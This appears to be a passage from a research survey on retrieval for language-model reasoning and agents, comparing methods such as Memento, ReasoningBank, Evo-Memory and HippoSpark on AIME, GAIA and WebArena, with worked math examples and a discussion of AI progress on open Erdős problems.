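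Removing the example before the solver writes its answer recovers part of the lost accuracy. The solver first reasons with the example in its prompt, then answers using only the question and that reasoning. Accuracy was higher than with an ordinary example but still below zero-shot, which suggests that much of the damage happens during the reasoning.

The full remedy, Insight-to-Solve, therefore removes the example earlier. The solver first writes down how the two problems resemble each other and how they differ. It then uses this comparison to pick out whatever strategy carries over, and solves the new problem given only that strategy. A longer version, in which the solver also revises its reasoning, raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 12.0 points over zero-shot. The basic version raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34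 to 48 percent. The gain for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, was 2.7 points, which is less than one of the 30 problems.

The procedure also makes the solver process the problem several times, which might help even without an example. *From Harm to Help* reports that the procedure beat other ways of using extra computation, so the repeated processing is probably not the only reason for the gain.

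Results for newer models are mixed. In MathNet-RAG, a retrieved problem made no clear difference to GPT-5's score. In *HIPPOSPARK*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a clear loss for OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.4 mini. They gave it the full solution of the most similar problem among 100 older AIME problems, provided the model had solved that problem correctly. On AIME 2024, with five attempts at each of 30 problems, its correct answers fell from 41 of 150 to 20. On the physics questions in GPQA Diamond, its accuracy fell from 63.4 to 45.9 percent.

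However, this test provides little evidence about long reasoning, because the model probably had no room to reason at length. Responses could have at most 8,000 tokens, and the zero-shot score of 27 percent on AIME 2024 is far below the 80 percent that DeepSeek-R1 reached without examples in the BoostStep experiments.

### Agents that reuse their own plans

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine and reacting to the results. It leaves a record of every attempt, so a store can grow without anyone writing solutions for it.

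In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such an agent for web research. GPT-4.1 plans the work, and a reasoning model, o3 or o4-mini, carries out the steps. Each stored case contains a task, its plan and whether the plan succeeded. For each new task, the agent adds a few cases to GPT-4.1's prompt rather than the reasoning model's.

The simpler of two selectors ranks cases by the cosine similarity of the task descriptions. The other is a small network that estimates Q(s, c), the chance of success on task s when the planner sees case c. After each attempt, training reduces

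−r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the network predicted a 0.9 chance of success, the loss is 0.11 when the attempt succeeds and 2.30 when it fails. LLM-R also learned from a solver, but its signal was how probable an example made a known answer. Here the signal is the outcome of the whole attempt, which rewards a case only if the agent did well with it. It is also a noisy signal, because an easy task succeeds with almost any case.

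Zhou and colleagues varied the number of cases on about 3,200 questions that require looking things up, drawn from seven collections. The first case brought most of the benefit. The average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with 32.

The choice of selector mattered less. After five rounds, accuracy was 84.47 percent without cases, 84.85 percent with cases chosen by similarity and 85.44 percent with cases chosen by the network. Compared with using no cases, these are gains of about 12 and 31 correct answers. Accuracy without cases had also risen, from 78.65 percent in the first round, so most of the improvement over five rounds did not come from the store.

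Repeated rounds also make the store easier to exploit. The agent built its store over three passes through the validation questions of GAIA, a test of multi-step research. By the second pass, the case most similar to a question could be the agent's own earlier attempt at it, recorded with whether it had worked, which is closer to a near-duplicate than to an analogous problem.

Another experiment avoids this weakness. The agent gathered cases from four of the question collections and used them on the other three, where scores rose by 4.7 to 9.6 points. This is good evidence that a plan can carry over to a different question. But the agent may be reusing a routine for searching and cross-checking that many questions share, whereas a hard mathematical problem may need an idea that few others use.

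Memento also did better with a planner that did not reason at length. When o3 replaced GPT-4.1 as the planner, with o3 still carrying out the steps, the average on GAIA fell from 70.9 to 63.0 percent. Zhou and colleagues found that o3 often answered directly without making a plan, or wrote plans too long to follow. The gains from cases therefore come from a planner unlike the solvers in *From Harm to Help*, although Zhou and colleagues did not present this comparison as a test of retrieval.

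### Storing lessons instead of attempts

The full record of an attempt is long, and much of it applies only to its own task. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores short lessons instead. After each task, the language model judges whether it succeeded and writes up to three notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The notes give strategies if the task succeeded and warnings if it failed. For a new task, Google's gemini-embedding-001 is used to find the most similar earlier task, and the agent receives only that task's notes.

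The notes raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5 to 48.8 percent on WebArena, a set of 684 tasks on copies of shopping, forum and other websites. Full records of earlier successes, retrieved the same way, raised the rate only to 42.1 percent. The gain therefore depended mostly on what was stored. Liang and colleagues similarly found that short strategies helped a solver in mathematics but a full worked example did not.

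The ablations used the 187 shopping tasks.

| What Gemini 2.5 Flash received | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No notes | 39.0 |
| Notes from successes only, one earlier task | 46.5 |
| Notes from successes and failures, one earlier task | 49.7 |
| The same, two earlier tasks | 46.0 |
| The same, three earlier tasks | 45.5 |
| The same, four earlier tasks | 44.4 |

Using notes from four earlier tasks instead of one reduced the number of completed tasks by about ten. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that additional notes bring conflicting or irrelevant advice. Including failures helped because the notes record what to avoid. Adding failures to a store of full records raised the success rate by only 1.1 points, and adding them to a system that stores routines lowered it by 2.2. The notes also remained useful despite errors in the model's judgement of its own attempts, which was right 72.7 percent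 of the time. Simulated accuracies between 70 and 90 percent gave similar results.

When the model made five attempts without notes and chose the best one itself, it completed 42.2 percent of the tasks, fewer than it completed in one attempt with retrieved notes. A perfect judge choosing from five attempts without notes could have raised this to 52.4 percent, but five attempts use about five times as many tokens as one, while the notes added only about 4 percent per task.

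Much of the benefit probably comes from learning how particular websites work. In one case, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without notes, it gave the latest date in a table of recent orders, but with notes from an earlier task, it opened the full order history. Such notes apply to later questions about the same shop. On the 29 tasks that involve several websites, the notes added only one completed task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and two with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

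Liu and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on mathematics, science and programming, and all three of their models did worse overall with its notes than with no notes. GPT-5.4 mini gained 4.7 points on AIME 2024 but lost 24.1 on physics. They built the notes in advance and kept them fixed, which is not quite how Ouyang and colleagues designed the system. The result still suggests that such general advice is less useful when each problem needs its own idea.

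### Whether gains follow similarity

If stored experience helps mainly where tasks repeat, it should help more when tasks are more alike. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) turned ten datasets into sequences of tasks, where the agent could use only its earlier tasks. After each task, it learned whether it had been right.

The study tested plain retrieval, which puts the most similar earlier tasks in the prompt, and ReMem, which also lets the agent prune and reorganize its store while it works. Each table entry gives the success rates in percent with no store, plain retrieval and ReMem, in that order.

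| Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47 / 43 / 60 | 17 / 17 / 13 |
| AIME 2025 | 47 / 47 / 53 | 13 / 17 / 13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48 / 42 / 51 | 55 / 70 / 67 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 12 / 59 / 66 | 18 / 74 / 92 |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid) | 61 / 56 / 53 | 51 / 62 / 73 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 12 / 17 / 22 | 17 / 72 / 83 |
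| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 24 / 53 / 58 | 10 / 46 / 62 |

Plain retrieval made almost no difference on the competition problems. An AIME set has 30 problems, so the store held at most 29 others, mostly from different areas of mathematics. The largest gains came in simulated environments, where the same rules and kinds of task recur. Some of those gains did not need a store, since Claude completed 51 percent of the household tasks and 75 percent of the planning puzzles by alternating between reasoning and acting, with no stored procedures.

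Wei and colleagues measured how similar the tasks in each dataset were by embedding them and averaging their distances from the centre. ReMem's gain over a baseline that keeps the agent's history was larger in datasets with more similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.717 for Gemini and 0.563 for Claude. If each of the ten datasets contributes one point, only the Gemini correlation is statistically significant, because the threshold is about 0.63. The datasets with similar tasks were also often interactive, and in those an agent can learn the rules of an environment as well as the solutions. GPQA is an exception, since its questions are varied but Claude still gained 15 points from plain retrieval.

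Task order also affected the results. Claude with plain retrieval completed an average of 69 percent of the household and science tasks when the hard ones came first and 57 percent when the easy ones came first. Experience of hard tasks seems to help with easy ones more than the reverse, so retrieval would probably help less with a problem harder than anything in the store.

### Retrieving at an obstacle

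All of these agents search before they start, when their only possible query is the task description. Unlike BoostStep, which searches at every step, HippoSpark searches only when the solver is stuck, using a description of the obstacle as the query.

At each point, HippoSpark's solver writes down what it has established and what it needs next. If an obvious operation, such as a routine simplification, leads from one to the other, the solver carries on. Otherwise it searches the store using both descriptions. Each stored card contains the same two kinds of description, a strategy for getting from the first to the second, and the formulas or checks it requires. The solver uses the card to write its next step, and a verifier accepts the step or sends it back. HippoSpark then discards the card so that it cannot influence later steps.

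Suppose the solver has reduced a problem to finding the smallest value of aᵃ(1 − a)¹⁻ᵃ for a between 0 and 1. The variable is in the exponents, and the solver needs a form it can minimize. A card for this situation recommends taking logarithms, which gives a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a). The derivative, log a − log(1 − a), is zero at a = 1/2, so the smallest value is 1/2. The card could come from a problem on any subject that reached a similar point. Similarly, a card from the pump problem might read "two rates act on one total, find the time" and could match the trains query although the stories differ.

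Liu and colleagues made the mathematical cards from 100 AIME problems set between 1983 and 2023. They tested the system on the 2024 and 2025 problems, with five attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts.

| What the solver received | Qwen3-32B, 2024 / 2025 | GPT-5.4 mini, 2024 / 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.3 / 14.7 | 27.3 / 25.3 |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 28.0 / 18.0 | 35.3 / 32.7 |
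| Full solution of the most similar problem | 26.7 / 19.3 | 13.3 / 18.0 |
| ReasoningBank's notes | 26.0 / 20.7 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| HippoSpark without its cards | 39.3 / 25.3 | 38.7 / 34.7 |
| HippoSpark | 48.7 / 31.3 | 50.7 / 41.3 |

The last two rows separate the effect of the cards from that of working in verified steps. The cards added between 6 and 12 points. They also raised the number of problems solved in at least one of the five attempts by three or four out of 30 in each test. These are among the larger gains from retrieval on competition mathematics, and the answers to the stored problems could not have helped. Some of the gain may come from the further model call that HippoSpark uses to adapt a card and fill in missing knowledge. That call amounts to asking for advice at a difficult point, so it might help even with a poor card.

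The researchers switched off Qwen3's long reasoning in the solvers to isolate the effect of the cards. With long reasoning on, a model might get past many of these obstacles without the cards, or it might benefit more from them because it can describe the obstacles better.

One success involved the parabola y = x² − 4, rotated by 60 degrees about the origin. The solver needed the equation of the rotated curve. The retrieved card advised expressing the old coordinates in terms of the new ones and substituting them into the original equation. A point (x, y) on the rotated curve came from (x/2 + √3y/2, −√3x/2 + y/2), so the equation is

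−√3x/2 + y/2 = (x/2 + √3y/2)² − 4

and the solver could continue with ordinary algebra.

A problem about a regular 24-gon shows how the method fails. The task is to count the ways of joining its vertices in pairs with 12 segments of equal length. A good approach is to fix k, the number of steps between the ends of each segment. Moving k steps at a time divides the vertices into closed loops. If a loop has an even number of vertices greater than two, there are two ways to pair neighbouring vertices in it. For k = 6 there are six loops of four vertices, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways. Adding the counts for all possible lengths gives 113.

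A search with the whole problem returned a triangle problem that also had equal segments, but its solution relied on similar triangles. HippoSpark's first query described the pairing problem correctly, but by the third turn the solver's reasoning and queries had shifted to triangles and tangents. The store then returned cards about tangents and chords, which matched the query but were irrelevant to the problem. As with searches that use a draft solution, if the solver misidentifies where it is stuck, it retrieves help for the wrong obstacle.

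The pattern held across 300 attempts by Qwen3-32B. The solver never searched in 32 of them, and the version without cards was right on 72 percent of those, compared with about 32 percent overall. The solver therefore usually skipped searching only when it needed no help. The cards clearly raised accuracy when it searched a few times, but the benefit became unreliable beyond about five searches.

Keeping the cards out of the main reasoning also seems important. When Liu and colleagues pasted them into the solution, the cards no longer consistently improved on using none, and the numbers of steps and searches roughly doubled. Insight-to-Solve likewise removes the example before the solver starts solving. Both results suggest that a worked solution can supply a useful idea but still do harm if its details remain visible while the model solves the new problem.

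Retrieval fails in a different way when the store holds few problems in a subject. Only five biology problems from GPQA went into the store, compared with 25 from physics and 27 from chemistry. For Qwen3-32B, the best card for each biology query had an average cosine similarity of 0.676, and HippoSpark normally rejects anything below 0.7. The researchers lowered the limit to 0.6 for biology so that the solver would receive something. In one question, the solver correctly queried the store for how to interpret a slope of −3.3 in a test that measures DNA by copying it repeatedly. It needed the fact that a tenfold dilution takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 extra rounds of doubling, but the search returned general advice about transferring parameters between settings. Cards improved the biology scores of two models and lowered that of the third.

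### Problems that nobody has solved

This shortage is most severe for an open problem, because no store contains its solution and perhaps none contains a problem solved by the same method. If p is zero, the average effect of retrieval in the simple formula is −h, which is a loss whenever irrelevant examples do harm. But the formula treats a method as a single thing, and a new proof may combine several well-known techniques.

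AI systems have solved many open problems in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The proof drew on a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more advances by a model named Astra, including solutions to three other Erdős problems.

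Other efforts have attempted many open problems. An agent that searches for formal proofs resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. On FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 open problems, the best score at publication was two problems, or 3 percent. OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts came mostly from single prompts.

Results like these can have different implications for retrieval, depending on how new the solution is. At one extreme, a system reproduces an existing solution that few people knew about, and a literature search could supply the whole answer, much as a near-duplicate does. At the other, a system recombines known techniques in a way that nobody had tried. The unit distance result is closer to the second extreme, and it shows that a model can apply a method in an unfamiliar field. Goudarzi and colleagues found the same ability on a small scale when they trained models on one topic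 and tested them on another.

A system's success in solving problems does not show that an embedding search supplied the method. A large model is trained on much of the published mathematics and can recall a technique without a store of solved problems, as in analogical prompting. A count of solved problems also does not separate the contributions of the model's own knowledge, the number of attempts, the proof checker and any search. The use of a single prompt does not rule out retrieval, because a system can look things up while it answers. To credit retrieval, researchers would have to run the same model on the same problems with and without a store of solved ones, using equal computation in both conditions.

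An ordinary similarity search might have been of little use for the unit distance problem. The problem's statement is about points and distances, so its nearest neighbours would probably be other problems about points and distances, whose methods mathematicians had presumably already tried. The useful technique came from a field with a different vocabulary. To find it, a search would have had to start from a description of what the proof needed at some intermediate step.

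A proof that needs two techniques from different fields is harder still. If a search had a hypothetical 30 percent chance of finding an example of each technique, and the two chances were independent, it would find both only 9 percent of the time. Searching separately at each obstacle, as HippoSpark does, would allow each query to describe one technique, but a person or program must first work out that the proof needs that technique.

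Retrieval has a clearer advantage with techniques newer than the model. Quanta Magazine reports that, within a few days of the May announcement, techniques related to the new unit distance proof led to solutions of other important problems. A model whose training ended before May could not have learned the argument from the proof, but a store could supply it the day after the announcement. Researchers could test this on those later problems by giving such a model the unit distance proof, an unrelated proof from the same area, or nothing, and counting how many problems it solves in each case. They could then check whether an embedding search, given only the statements of the later problems, would have found the unit distance proof.
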